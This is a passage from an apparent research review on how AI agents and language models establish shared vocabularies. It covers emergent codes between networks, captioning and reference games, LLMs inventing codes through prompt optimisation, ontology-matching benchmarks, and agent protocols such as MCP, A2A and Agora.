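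Differences between the networks mattered more when the agents had to use their code for something new. The table gives the accuracy for 64-number messages without further training.

| Test photographs | Chance (%) | Same network (%) | Different networks (%) | All seven trained together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of object | 1.6 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Candidates all of one familiar kind | 3.1 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 36.5 |
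| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 1.6 | 94.8 | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| Scenes | 1.6 | 100 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| Celebrities' faces | 1.6 | 98.1 | 48.1 | 38.3 |
| Small, low-resolution photographs | 1.6 | 80.5 | 25.8 | 27.8 |

On familiar objects, pairs of agents with the same network perform as well as pairs with different networks. On faces, pairs with the same network are twice as accurate. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that mixed groups are less likely to settle on the low-level visual details that help to tell faces apart. Two agents with the same network detect the same details, so they can use any of them. On most of the unfamiliar tests, accuracy also varies widely between pairs in the jointly trained group, which the averages don't show.

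Messages from one pair of agents show how a code can fit the training photographs without meaning quite what a person would assume. One feature of the messages was strongest for black dogs of various breeds on white backgrounds. Among photographs of scenes, the closest matches contained no dogs, and most showed dark things against something white, including killer whales and people in black clothes. Someone who had seen only the training photographs might well have translated the feature as "black dog".

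A newcomer could learn an existing code quickly. Mahaut and colleagues kept the trained agents' layers fixed, added an agent with a different network, and trained only the newcomer's layer. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, and the average was 95 per cent for a code made by a pair and 97 per cent for a code made by a group. Newcomers based on four networks not used before exceeded 95 per cent after one pass through the training photographs. The full group, starting from scratch, needed 24 passes to reach its best accuracy, or about three and a half per agent, because each agent took part in only a seventh of the games.

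Mahaut and colleagues found no significant link between how similar two networks' representations were and how accurately or quickly the agents learned to communicate. Nearly every pair reached close to 100 per cent accuracy, which left little variation for similarity to explain. The experiment shows that separately trained networks have enough in common for a thin layer to connect them. But that layer must first be trained with a partner whose code is already fixed or is developing alongside it, so two such robots could not communicate as soon as they met.

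### Two captioning models that learn each other's words

In *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game* (2025), Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words, on different captioned photographs and then paired them. The two agents communicate with English captions instead of lists of numbers. They look at the same picture and take turns proposing a caption. The listener either adopts the proposal or keeps its current caption, and both agents later train on the captions they end up with. Taniguchi and colleagues had earlier designed a similar game for single names.

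The rule for adopting a caption comes from statistics. Let z_S be the speaker's representation of the picture and z_L the listener's. Each agent can estimate p(z | c), how probable its own representation would be if the caption c were right. A caption that suits both agents should have a high value of

p(c | z_S, z_L) ∝ p(c) × p(z_S | c) × p(z_L | c),

where p(c) is the caption's probability before anyone sees the picture and ∝ means "is proportional to". Neither agent can calculate this, because neither has access to the other's representation.

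The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics, gets around this by comparing one caption with another. If the listener's current caption is c and the speaker proposes c*, the listener should switch with probability min(1, R), where

R = [p(c* | z_S, z_L) × q(c)] / [p(c | z_S, z_L) × q(c*)].

Here q(c) is the probability that the speaker would propose c, which corrects for captions that the speaker proposes often. The speaker chooses captions according to its own view of the picture, so q(c) is roughly proportional to p(c) × p(z_S | c). Substituting this gives

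R = [p(c*) p(z_S | c*) p(z_L | c*) × p(c) p(z_S | c)] / [p(c) p(z_S | c) p(z_L | c) × p(c*) p(z_S | c*)]

= p(z_L | c*) / p(z_L | c).

The terms that depend on the speaker cancel, so R is how well the new caption fits the listener's own view, divided by how well the current caption does. If the new caption fits twice as well, R is 2 and the listener always switches, and if it fits a quarter as well, the listener switches one time in four. By repeating this, the agents approximately sample captions that suit them both, without access to each other's internal states.

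The cancellation requires both agents to have the same prior over captions, p(c). Models trained on different captions are unlikely to have exactly the same prior. If the speaker tends to use certain phrases, the simplified rule will make the listener accept them somewhat too readily.

Matsui and colleagues first paired an agent trained on COCO's careful descriptions of objects with one trained on CC3M, a set of web images with looser captions. The COCO agent initially described a drawing of a bee as "a white bird with flowers on it". After the game, it called the drawing a vector illustration of a honeybee. It had learned the terms "vector illustration" and "honeybee", which don't appear in COCO's captions, from its partner.

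A second experiment measured how such words spread. Matsui and colleagues divided COCO's object categories between two agents, so that "person" was the only category both had learned. The agents then played the game with 15,000 other photographs. The researchers scored the category words in the agents' captions from 0 to 1, with both wrong and missing words lowering the score. Their scores rose from 0.37 and 0.35 to about 0.46 and 0.44. A single agent trained on all the categories scored 0.53, so the game closed roughly half the gap.

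Much of the improvement came from letting the listener refuse captions. When agents accepted every caption, they reached only 0.38 and 0.39, because they learned their partner's categories while forgetting their own. The agent that had learned about frisbees then wrote "baseball bats" for a picture of men with a frisbee, the kind of mistake its partner used to make. When agents could refuse captions, both wrote "frisbees". Refusal reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. On its own kind of photograph, the COCO agent in the first experiment fell from 31.6 to 20.8 with refusal and to 9.6 without it, on a 100-point measure of overlap with human captions.

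The two agents had the same design and saw the same pictures, so they differed less than two companies' products would. They also never had to work out which object their partner was looking at. They started with ordinary English words, which made it possible to compare their captions with human ones, so agents that agreed on the wrong word for a frisbee would have scored badly.

### Two language models with no words in common

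In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) paired language models from different providers and prevented them from using English with each other. The sender, GLM-5, sees an object written as a short string of letters, such as "zjvx", and sends a message of two other letters. The receiver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has to find the object in a list of candidates. Afterwards, both learn only whether the choice was right.

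The models' weights never change. Each agent sees a record of up to 19 past rounds, which is too few for a complete dictionary. An optimiser rewrites the agent's prompt by asking another language model, normally Claude Opus 4.8, to study the agent's own rounds and propose a better prompt. The optimiser keeps the new prompt if the score improves. The sender's and receiver's optimisers run separately.

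Anand and colleagues designed two versions of the game. In the four-letter version, each letter is one of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 objects. A message has 12 symbols of two kinds, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible messages, just enough to give each object its own. Three symbols can distinguish 2³ = 8 letters, so the sender can give every letter its own block of three. In the agents' code, "zjvx" became ggm mgm gmm mmm. A receiver that guesses this object correctly can learn the blocks for all four letters at once.

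In the three-letter version, each letter is one of six, so there are 6³ = 216 objects. Messages have only eight symbols. Two symbols can distinguish four letters, which is too few, so each letter needs a block of three, and three blocks take nine symbols. But eight symbols still allow 2⁸ = 256 different messages, more than enough if the sender encodes the whole object at once. It can do so by treating the object as a number in base six. With x = 0, z = 1, j = 2, k = 3, q = 4 and b = 5, the object "kbq" is

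3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142.

In binary, 142 is 10001110, since 128 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 142. With w for 1 and p for 0, the message is wpppwwwp. The receiver reverses the calculation by dividing 142 by 36, which gives 3 with remainder 34, then dividing 34 by 6, which gives 5 with remainder 4. This code is harder to discover because changing one letter can change symbols throughout the message.

| | Four-letter game | Three-letter game |
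|---|---|---|
| Objects | 4,096 | 216 |
| Symbols needed with a block for each letter | 12 | 9 |
| Symbols allowed | 12 | 8 |
| Candidates shown to the receiver | 8 | 20 |
| Accuracy by chance | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| Accuracy from repeated patterns alone | 0.589 | 0.056 |
| Best accuracy with the original method | 0.906 | 0.112 |

The figures for repeated patterns are the fairer baseline, because a receiver that sees the same block twice in a message can look for a candidate with a repeated letter without knowing what any block means. In the four-letter game, the agents clearly beat this baseline on objects they had not met before. When Anand and colleagues removed the record of past rounds, the agents scored 0.333 with their original prompts. Adding the code to both prompts raised this to 0.906.

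The original method failed in the three-letter game, although the receiver could use the code. When the experimenters gave it the sender's rule in words, its accuracy rose from 0.060 to 0.968. The method failed because the receiver had too few examples to discover the rule itself. There are 5,760 possible rules of this kind, counting every way to number the letters and to read the strings. Three correct object-message pairs identify the rule in 69 per cent of cases, but the receiver's record contained only 1.17 on average. The sender was also inconsistent and often used one message for several objects. In the best run, 124 of the 216 objects shared a message with another object.

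Anand and colleagues made three changes:

- The sender's optimiser now penalised prompts that led to the same message for different objects.
- The receiver's record dropped failed rounds first, so that successful ones stayed visible.
- The sender's prompt was optimised until its code had settled, and only then the receiver's.

The penalty led the sender to a stable base-six code in four of seven attempts. One of the failures shows why feedback from a partner can mislead. The optimiser had written the correct rule into the sender's prompt, but the rounds scored zero because the receiver was still guessing. The optimiser treated these scores as evidence against the rule and rewrote the prompt to forbid it. Keeping successful rounds modestly improved the receiver's accuracy, from 0.091 to 0.145 and from 0.055 to 0.096 in two comparisons with a fixed sender.

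With all three changes, one run out of ten succeeded fully, with an accuracy of 0.878 on new objects, while the other nine averaged 0.141. In one of these nine, the receiver's prompt divided the message into blocks of three, three and two symbols, as if each block stood for a letter. This reading is wrong, but it gives the right first letter for 144 of the 216 objects because the highest digits of a number affect its first symbols most. Choosing at random among candidates with that first letter would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, four times as often as chance, so a wrong reading can earn enough reward to persist.

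Although the players came from different providers, Claude Opus 4.8 normally wrote the prompts for both, so it could have brought the same habits to each side, such as numbering letters in binary. It could not have found the code just by numbering the letters as listed, because the sender's and receiver's instructions ordered them differently. In four other runs, Anand and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the receiver's prompts, while the sender kept a prompt written with Claude Opus 4.8. All four succeeded, with an average accuracy of 0.873.

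The result depends on which model plays which role. When the players swapped roles in the three-letter game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, now the sender, failed to settle on a code in both attempts. A stronger sender, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found a perfect base-six code, but it and the receiver, GLM-5, still identified only 13.6 per cent of new objects.

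## Methods and tests for matching agents' vocabularies

The two language models in the letter-string game had to invent a code from nothing. Companies more often have two complete vocabularies, written by different people, that nobody has connected. Since 2004, computer scientists in a field called ontology matching have compared programs for connecting such vocabularies. They study differences between documents, like the two catalogues behind the order for 500 units, not differences in how models were trained.

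### Ontologies and correspondences

An ontology is a formal list of the classes, properties and relations that a system uses to describe its domain. A supplier's ontology might have a class "bracket" under a broader class "fitting", a property "pack size", and item 40127 as an instance of "bracket". An ontology can also contain axioms, rules that a reasoning program can draw conclusions from, such as "nothing is both a piece and a box".

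A correspondence links an entity in one ontology to an entity in another. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, write it as

⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two entities, r is the relation between them and c is a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. The relation is normally "equivalent" (≡), "narrower than" (⊑) or "broader than" (⊒). For example, ⟨steel bracket, bracket, ⊑, 0.9⟩ means that the buyer's "steel bracket" is probably a kind of what the supplier calls a "bracket". A set of correspondences is an alignment.

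None of these relations fits the 500 units, because a box of twelve brackets is not equivalent to a bracket, and neither is a kind of the other. The correct link multiplies the supplier's quantity by twelve to get the buyer's. Researchers use the term "complex correspondence" for a link that needs a calculation or more than two entities.

### How a matcher works

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper on comparing formal versions of laws, lists what a matching program can use: the names of entities, their place in the hierarchy, their instances and the axioms. Two classes are more likely to match if they have similar names or synonyms, if their parent classes match, or if the same items appear under both. The program combines these clues into a score for each pair of entities and then chooses which pairs to keep.

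The method for choosing pairs can matter more than their scores. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) used stable matching, which gives each entity at most one partner and ensures that no two entities score higher with each other than with the partners they have. On a standard test with human and mouse anatomy, this raised the overall score from 0.728 to 0.832 out of 1. Changing the weights of the clues moved the overall score by less than 0.004.

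Stable matching can't correct clues that all point the wrong way. Suppose the buyer orders in units (single parts) and cases (of twelve), while the supplier's words are "piece" and "unit". A program that relies on names might produce these scores:

| | Supplier's "unit" | Supplier's "piece" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's "unit" | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Buyer's "case" | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The correct pairs are "unit" with "piece" and "case" with "unit". But the two "units" score higher with each other than with anything else, so stable matching pairs them. That leaves "case" paired with "piece", and most programs would discard that pair because its score of 0.30 is too low.

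Some matchers also check the chosen pairs for contradictions. If the buyer's ontology has an axiom that a unit contains one part, and the supplier's has one that a unit contains twelve, a reasoning program can show that nothing could be a unit in both senses. The matcher then drops the pair. The wrong pair passes the check unless both firms wrote down the pack size and the matcher has also connected the two properties that record it.

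### Scoring an alignment

Researchers test a matcher by comparing its alignment with a reference alignment, usually one that experts made or checked. Precision is the share of the proposed correspondences that are right, and recall is the share of the true correspondences that the matcher found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose there are 100 true correspondences, and a matcher proposes 90, of which 72 are right. Then

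- precision = 72/90 = 0.80,
- recall = 72/100 = 0.72,
- F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) = 1.152/1.52 ≈ 0.76.

All mistakes count equally, whether the 18 wrong correspondences concern only classes that nobody will order from or include one that equates the two "units".

A program can also score well by finding only the obvious matches. In the anatomy test, pairing identical names gives a precision of 0.997, a recall of 0.622 and an F1 of 0.766. The organisers therefore also report recall without those trivial pairs. This recall is zero for the program that pairs identical names and 0.82 for the best system.

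The reference used to score systems can itself be debatable. For a set of ontologies about organising conferences, the evaluation's organisers asked a group of people whether they agreed with each correspondence in the reference. When the organisers counted as correct only the correspondences that at least half the group accepted, F1 rose for six of the seven systems.

### Results of the 2025 evaluation

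Those tests belong to the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), an annual comparison of matchers. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 groups of tests, called tracks. The table gives the best F1 in several tracks.

| What the systems had to match | Best F1 | System |
|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | 0.94 | Matcha |
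| Fan encyclopedias on films, games and comics | 0.90 | DogMa |
| Conference organisation | 0.65 | ALIN |
| Recycling and materials | 0.65 | LogMap |
| Vocabularies in the humanities | 0.64 | Matcha |
| Conference organisation, across languages | 0.44 | LSMatch-Multilingual |
| Archaeology, in and across four languages | 0.33 | Agent-OM |
| Product classifications | 0.09 | MDMapper |

Pour and colleagues note that the best systems on the older tracks have made little substantial progress and seem to have reached a plateau.

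The last row is the closest to a purchasing agent's work. It covers four product classifications that companies use: GPC, UNSPSC, ETIM and eClass. The track was new in 2025, and matchers must find broader, narrower and overlapping classes as well as equivalent ones. The reference contains 19,620 correspondences between GPC and UNSPSC, but only 255 (1.3 per cent) are equivalences. Most of the others are overlaps, where two classes share some products but not all. A matcher that found every equivalence and nothing else would therefore have an F1 of less than 0.03.

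Almost all of the 0.09 comes from one pair, ETIM and eClass, where nearly two thirds of the correspondences are equivalences and MDMapper reached 0.44. MDMapper averaged 0.004 on the other four pairs. The organisers also tried a measure that gives partial credit when the predicted and correct classes share some subclasses, but the best average was 0.13. OAEI (2026) kept the track for the following campaign, whose results were due at the end of September 2026.

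Only two systems entered the track for complex correspondences, the kind needed for the 500 units. Matcha was the only entrant in the manually checked part of that track, and none of its complex correspondences was correct.

### Language models as matchers

The simplest way to match terms with a language model is to give it both lists and ask which terms match. Macilenti, Stellato and Fiorelli (2024), in *Prompting is not all you need*, tried this with GPT-4 on an alignment from outside the OAEI's tests. According to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, a prompting method that had worked on those tests lost most of its accuracy on this larger, unpublished alignment. It failed on pairs where one concept was broader than the other, and Macilenti and colleagues blamed the drop on these pairs and on the number of candidates.

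Later systems use the language model for less of the matching. LogMap, an established matcher that doesn't need a language model, marks the pairs it can't classify with confidence. Lushnei and colleagues passed only these pairs to a language model, which had to answer true or false to questions such as whether "alveolus epithelium", under "lung epithelium", means the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", under "Epithelium".

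The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82 per cent of the correct pairs and rejected 73 per cent of the wrong ones, on average over nine tasks. LogMap's own decisions on these pairs were only slightly better than chance. But using the language model's answers raised LogMap's average F1 only from 0.737 to 0.749, because the model could remove wrong pairs but could not find matches that LogMap had never proposed. The combined system came second of ten in the OAEI's 2025 biomedical track.

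Lushnei and colleagues found that the model helped LogMap about as much as a simulated expert who gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Such an expert does not help every matcher. In the OAEI's interactive track, ALIN had an F1 of 0.665 on the conference ontologies without an expert. A perfect expert raised this to 0.79, but one with a 20 per cent error rate lowered it to 0.635.

The models may have seen the OAEI's published answers in training. To test for this, Lushnei and colleagues asked a model about pairs of identifiers without giving it their names. It did no better than guessing, so it probably had not memorised the answer files. It could still have learned the same synonyms from medical texts, and it would have no such texts to draw on when matching terms in a private price list.

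Agent-OM gives a language model more control over the matching. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes two versions, one using commercial models and a cheaper one using open models. Agent-OM came second in anatomy, with an F1 of 0.92, and first in multilingual archaeology, but it scored only 0.21 on one pair of cancer vocabularies, the lowest of any system on that pair.

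These systems mostly look for equivalents. An agent that receives an unfamiliar term doesn't know in advance whether its own vocabulary has an equivalent or only something broader. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMap*, built a matcher that has to decide. For each source term it works as follows:

1. It retrieves the five target terms with the most similar embeddings.
2. A language model looks for an equivalent among them.
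3. If it finds one, a second prompt compares that term with its closest parent and child, in case one of them is a better fit.
4. If it finds none, another prompt looks for the nearest broader term. If none of the five is broader, the system moves up to their parents, and then to their grandparents.
5. A separate program looks for identical names or synonyms among the top 20 terms, and can overrule a "broader" answer.

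With GPT-4.1-mini, AgentMap identified the right equivalent for 75 to 98 per cent of terms, depending on the pair of ontologies. When the right answer was a broader term, it succeeded in only 17 to 51 per cent of cases. When Song and colleagues told the system that it needed a broader term, its accuracy on these cases rose only to between 28 and 56 per cent, so choosing the relation was not the main difficulty.

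The test is strict because only the nearest broader term counts. An agent that classed "steel bracket" as a kind of "fitting" would score zero if "bracket" was available, even though a steel bracket is a fitting. These experiments also used small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. AgentMap instructs the model to reject terms that are related only as part and whole, so even a perfect version would omit the link between a bracket and a box of brackets.

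### Agents that negotiate or repair an alignment

All these matchers read both ontologies, but a supplier may not want to show a customer its whole price list. Several researchers have the agents work out an alignment between themselves instead. *Negotiating over Ontological Correspondences with Asymmetric and Incomplete Knowledge*, by Payne and Tamma, considers agents that each know different correspondences and may not know all of them. The agents have to select a logically coherent set.

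In such a negotiation, agents propose correspondences, reject them or argue against them until they agree on a set. For example, the buyer's agent might propose that its "unit" is equivalent to the seller's "unit" because the names are identical. The seller's agent could object that its unit is a pack of twelve, and propose "piece" instead. If each word may have only one equivalent, the two proposals conflict, and the agents have to decide which is better supported. The seller's agent has disclosed only two entries from its price list.

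Agents can reduce the work further by discussing only the words they need for the current task. In *A Dialogue Protocol to Support Meaning Negotiation*, Santos, Tamma and colleagues have agents agree on how to translate the concepts in one agent's request into the other's ontology. In *Large Language Model Assisted Multi-Agent Dialogue for Ontology Alignment*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) add a language model to support the agents during negotiation, and report that this reduces the need for a human expert.

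To negotiate what their words mean, agents need a meta-language, which is a shared language for talking about those words. Agents built on language models can use English for this. However, a seller's agent, for example, can object to another agent's meaning of "unit" only if someone brings up the word.

Agents can also explain a concept with examples. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" agent wants to query a database whose ontology differs from its own. The teacher names one person who fits the query, such as a member of a conference's programme committee, and one who doesn't. The "student" agent that runs the database returns everyone it thinks the teacher means, and the teacher learns how good the result was before giving the next example. After a few rounds, the student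 understood the query well. For the parts order, one past delivery would be enough: "Order 812 was for 10 units, and 120 brackets arrived."

Other agents start with an alignment that may be wrong and correct it when an exchange fails. In simulations by the computer scientist Jérôme Euzenat, one agent uses a correspondence to tell another which class an object belongs to. If the second agent can see that the object doesn't belong there, the agents delete the correspondence or replace it with a weaker one, for example by changing "equivalent" to "narrower". The buyer's agent could correct its alignment this way after counting 6,000 parts, and could find the pack size by dividing 6,000 by 500. But it would learn nothing from orders for the pumps that come one to a box.

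### Learning word meanings from a shared task

*Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) also removes the meta-language. Each agent knows only the rules of the task, expressed in its own vocabulary. The agents can't discuss words, point at objects or find out whether a task succeeded. When an agent receives an unknown word, it checks which of its own words the rules would allow at that moment.

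In their example, an Italian waiter serves an English-speaking customer. The rules let the customer name a drink only directly after the waiter asks what they want to drink, and a size only directly after the waiter asks for the size. The waiter gives each possible translation of a foreign word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the simpler of the two methods, each new weight before rescaling is

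- w + 0.3w = 1.3w if the rules allow that translation,
- w − 0.3w = 0.7w if they don't.

The waiter then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the waiter has just asked what the customer would like to drink, and the customer says "beer". We consider five possible translations. The waiter has never heard the word, so each starts at 0.2.

| Translation of "beer" | Starting weight | Allowed now? | After the update | After rescaling |
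|---|---|---|---|---|
| *birra* (beer) | 0.20 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.245 |
| *vino* (wine) | 0.20 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.245 |
| *acqua* (water) | 0.20 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.245 |
| *media* (pint) | 0.20 | No | 0.14 | 0.132 |
| *piccola* (half pint) | 0.20 | No | 0.14 | 0.132 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The waiter now knows that "beer" is more likely to mean a drink than a size, but not which drink, so it picks one of the three at random and continues. Only a task with different rules can help it tell which drink is meant, for example one where the customer may order beer or wine but not water. The waiter has to encounter "beer" in enough different tasks for *birra* to become the most likely meaning.

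An earlier mistake can make the right translation look impossible. Suppose the waiter took "water" to mean *vino*, and the rules forbid ordering both wine and beer. When the customer then says "beer", the waiter will reject *birra*, although the mistake was in translating "water". In Chocron and Schorlemmer's second method, the waiter checks which rule the translation would break. If the rule involves two of the customer's words, the waiter lowers the weights of both translations, and lowers each weight more when he is more confident in the other translation.

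The tests of both methods used simulated agents with ten-word vocabularies and randomly generated rules. The table shows how many conversations the agents needed for their alignments to reach an average F1 of 0.8.

| Rules in each task | Simple method | Method that considers the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not reached in 200 | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
| 10 | 101 | 57 |
| 12 | 47 | 33 |

More rules exclude more wrong translations, so the agents learn faster. Chocron and Schorlemmer also started agents with a faulty alignment, with a precision and recall of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and had them repair it in the same way. The second method had the greatest advantage with the worst alignments.

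The experiment's design made the agents' task easier. The researchers made each pair of vocabularies by renaming the words in a single set of rules, so every word had exactly one correct translation. The partners also ran the same learning program. Two firms' catalogues would be harder to match because their classes overlap instead of corresponding one to one.

In the order for 500 units, the rules of ordinary purchasing would not show whether "unit" means a part or a box. A buyer may ask a price, place an order and receive a confirmation in either case, so both translations would gain weight together. A rule that no order may exceed 1,000 parts would distinguish between the two, because an order for 500 boxes would break it.

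Even then, the seller's agent would not start with equal weights, since "unit" already appears in its own price list. Suppose it gives "box" a weight of 0.95 and "part" 0.05. On an order where only "part" is allowed, it will use that reading, but afterwards "box" still has a weight of 0.91. "Part" becomes the preferred reading only after five such orders. Until then, the agent would keep sending boxes on any order of 80 units or fewer, where both readings are allowed.

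### What message standards fix

An agent can check for a mismatch more easily if messages are labelled with the vocabulary they use. FIPA, a standards body founded in 1996 for software agents, included such a label in its message language. A FIPA message has a type, such as "request" or "inform", and separate fields for the content, the language the content is written in and, optionally, the ontology that defines its terms. If the buyer's agent named one ontology and the seller's agent named another, either agent could tell that "unit" might need translating.

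Naming an ontology is useful only if it covers the words that matter. *An Ontology to support automated negotiation* (Fernandez and Ito, 2017) defines general concepts such as a bid, a party and the object of a negotiation, and leaves the objects themselves to a second ontology for the specific field. In the paper's simulation, cars that all used the same two ontologies voted on the settings of traffic lights. Agents that shared only the general ontology would agree that "500 units" was the object of a bid, but not on what a unit was.

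The newer standards rely more on ordinary language. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. In the 2025 versions of its specification, each tool has a name, usually a plain-text description, and a schema that sets the format of its inputs. The schema for a supplier's ordering tool could require the quantity to be a whole number, which would exclude "about 500" but accept 500 whether it meant parts or boxes. The developer can prevent this confusion by writing "number of boxes, 12 parts each" in the field's description, but the protocol doesn't require it.

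Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for exchanges between agents, in 2025. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and messages can contain text, files or structured data. The 2025 specification has no required field for an ontology. An agent can declare an extension, identified by a web address, and an industry could use one to require a common vocabulary. Two agents that follow only the basic standard can exchange the order for 500 units without a format error.

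Agora, a protocol that researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2024, lets agents write their own rules for communicating. Two agents start by exchanging messages in natural language. If they expect to send the same kind of message often, they write a protocol document that describes the message's format and what each part means. Their models can then write ordinary code to handle those messages, which is cheaper than having a model read each one. Every message includes a hash of the document, a short string calculated from its text, so both agents can check that they have the same version. Other agents can reuse the document.

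| Standard | What it fixes | Where a definition of "unit" could go |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA's message language | Message types and fields | In the ontology that the message names |
| MCP | The format of a tool's inputs and outputs | In the tool's description or schema |
| A2A | The format of messages, tasks and skill cards | In the message itself, or in an extension |
| Agora | How agents refer to a protocol document | In that document |

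If an Agora document includes "quantity: the number of single parts", both agents' code will count parts, and later partners will use the same definition. If it includes only "quantity: the number of units", the hash will match but the error will remain. The error could also spread, because each new partner may write code for that line according to its own catalogue.

An agent must also be able to use a definition once it has one. Rovai tested a language model's answers about an ontology. The model's F1 was 0.431 with no access to the ontology, 0.323 when it read the raw file, and 0.717 when it had tools for querying the ontology through MCP. Attaching a long catalogue to an order may therefore help less than letting the other agent look up one entry.

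For products, companies can avoid much of the translation by using identifiers that mean the same thing in every catalogue. GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes, has companies assign different Global Trade Item Numbers to a single item and a box of that item. An order that uses these numbers shows whether the buyer wants 500 brackets or 500 boxes of them, whatever either firm calls a unit. For goods without such numbers, the United Nations publishes standard codes for units of measure and types of packaging. The buyer's agent still has to copy the right number. If its catalogue lists the box's number beside the word "bracket", it will order 6,000 brackets instead of 500, and the order will still follow the standard.

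## Reference games played by language models

Many things have no item number or settled name, so people agree on a name as they talk, as the students did with "the ice skater". Two language models could succeed at the same task without working out a name together, if they already describe the figure in the same words. Changing partners would help tell these two explanations apart. A name that one pair has worked out should be of little use to an outsider, while a description that comes from shared training should work between any two agents with that training, even if they have never met.

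### People and models describing baskets

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared people with vision-language models in a version of the tangram experiment. The director described 12 pictures of baskets in a text chat, and the matcher had to pick them out from a set that included a few extra pictures and put them in the same order. Both could write as much as they liked. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, so the 89 pairs produced 356 dialogues. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, and pairs without a person were two copies of it.

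| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds | Words per round | Words reused from the previous description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% | About 450 at first, falling by 75 a round | Over 50% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of all at first, with no clear change | The most of any group, with only a slight fall | Low |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% at first, falling by about 15 points a round | About twice as many as two people at first, with no clear fall | Over 50% at first, then falling quickly |
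| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% | 1,355 at first and 1,384 at the end | At least 60% |

Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more concise. By the third round, one pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". The pairs of model copies used about 37 content words per basket in both the first and last rounds. Their matchers often repeated a whole description back, such as "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", and asked the director to confirm it. This repetition was weak evidence that they had understood each other, because the matcher sometimes placed the wrong basket even after the director said yes.

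The falling accuracy is weaker evidence about reference than it looks, because in later rounds GPT-5.2 as director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to keep track of the task. Zeng and colleagues also ran a few games with reasoning turned on, and others in which GPT-5.2 played with a model from another developer, but they ran each version at most twice.

| Pair | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) |
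|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.2, no reasoning (18 pairs) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Two copies, low reasoning | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Two copies, medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Two copies, high reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| The same two, roles swapped | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
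| The same two, roles swapped | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

With reasoning on, the steady decline disappeared. Zeng and colleagues still see no sign of common ground in these games, because accuracy did not rise from round to round. But the pairs began with 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets correct, so accuracy had little room to rise.

The last four rows are the direct test of separately trained models, and all four pairs did worse than the copies. Zeng and colleagues did not pair Gemini with Gemini or Claude with Claude, so the difference in training may not be the cause. One of those models may have been worse at this task with these instructions. A numbering error could also misplace every basket after it. With one or two games per row, the results are little more than a reason to run the experiment properly.

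Other tests of model pairs also found no human-like naming. *TRACE* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and Conwell with five models from three developers. Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of a tangram game, while pairs of agents developed no comparable shared names.

### Copies that improve with practice

One experiment did find that copies learn from playing together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangram figures, each of which came up once per block for five blocks. The partners took turns as director. The matcher could not ask questions, but after every guess both partners saw which figure the director had meant.

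Two copies of GPT-5 chose the right figure 56 per cent of the time in the first block, 86 per cent in the second and 99 per cent by the fourth. Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 per cent. People shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, but the copies only went from 58 to 56. The copies reused far more of their earlier wording than people did. They mostly described shapes and angles, whereas 68 per cent of the human descriptions were comparisons such as "the ice skater".

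Jones and colleagues argue from the low starting score that the copies did not already match, and that the pairs must have built their agreement together. The history of the game clearly helped, but an agent that has once seen which figure a 58-word description belongs to can recognise that description when it comes back, whichever copy wrote it. Jones and colleagues did not try replacing one partner halfway through with a copy from another game, which would show whether the pair had a pact or whether each agent had separately learned how GPT-5 describes these figures.

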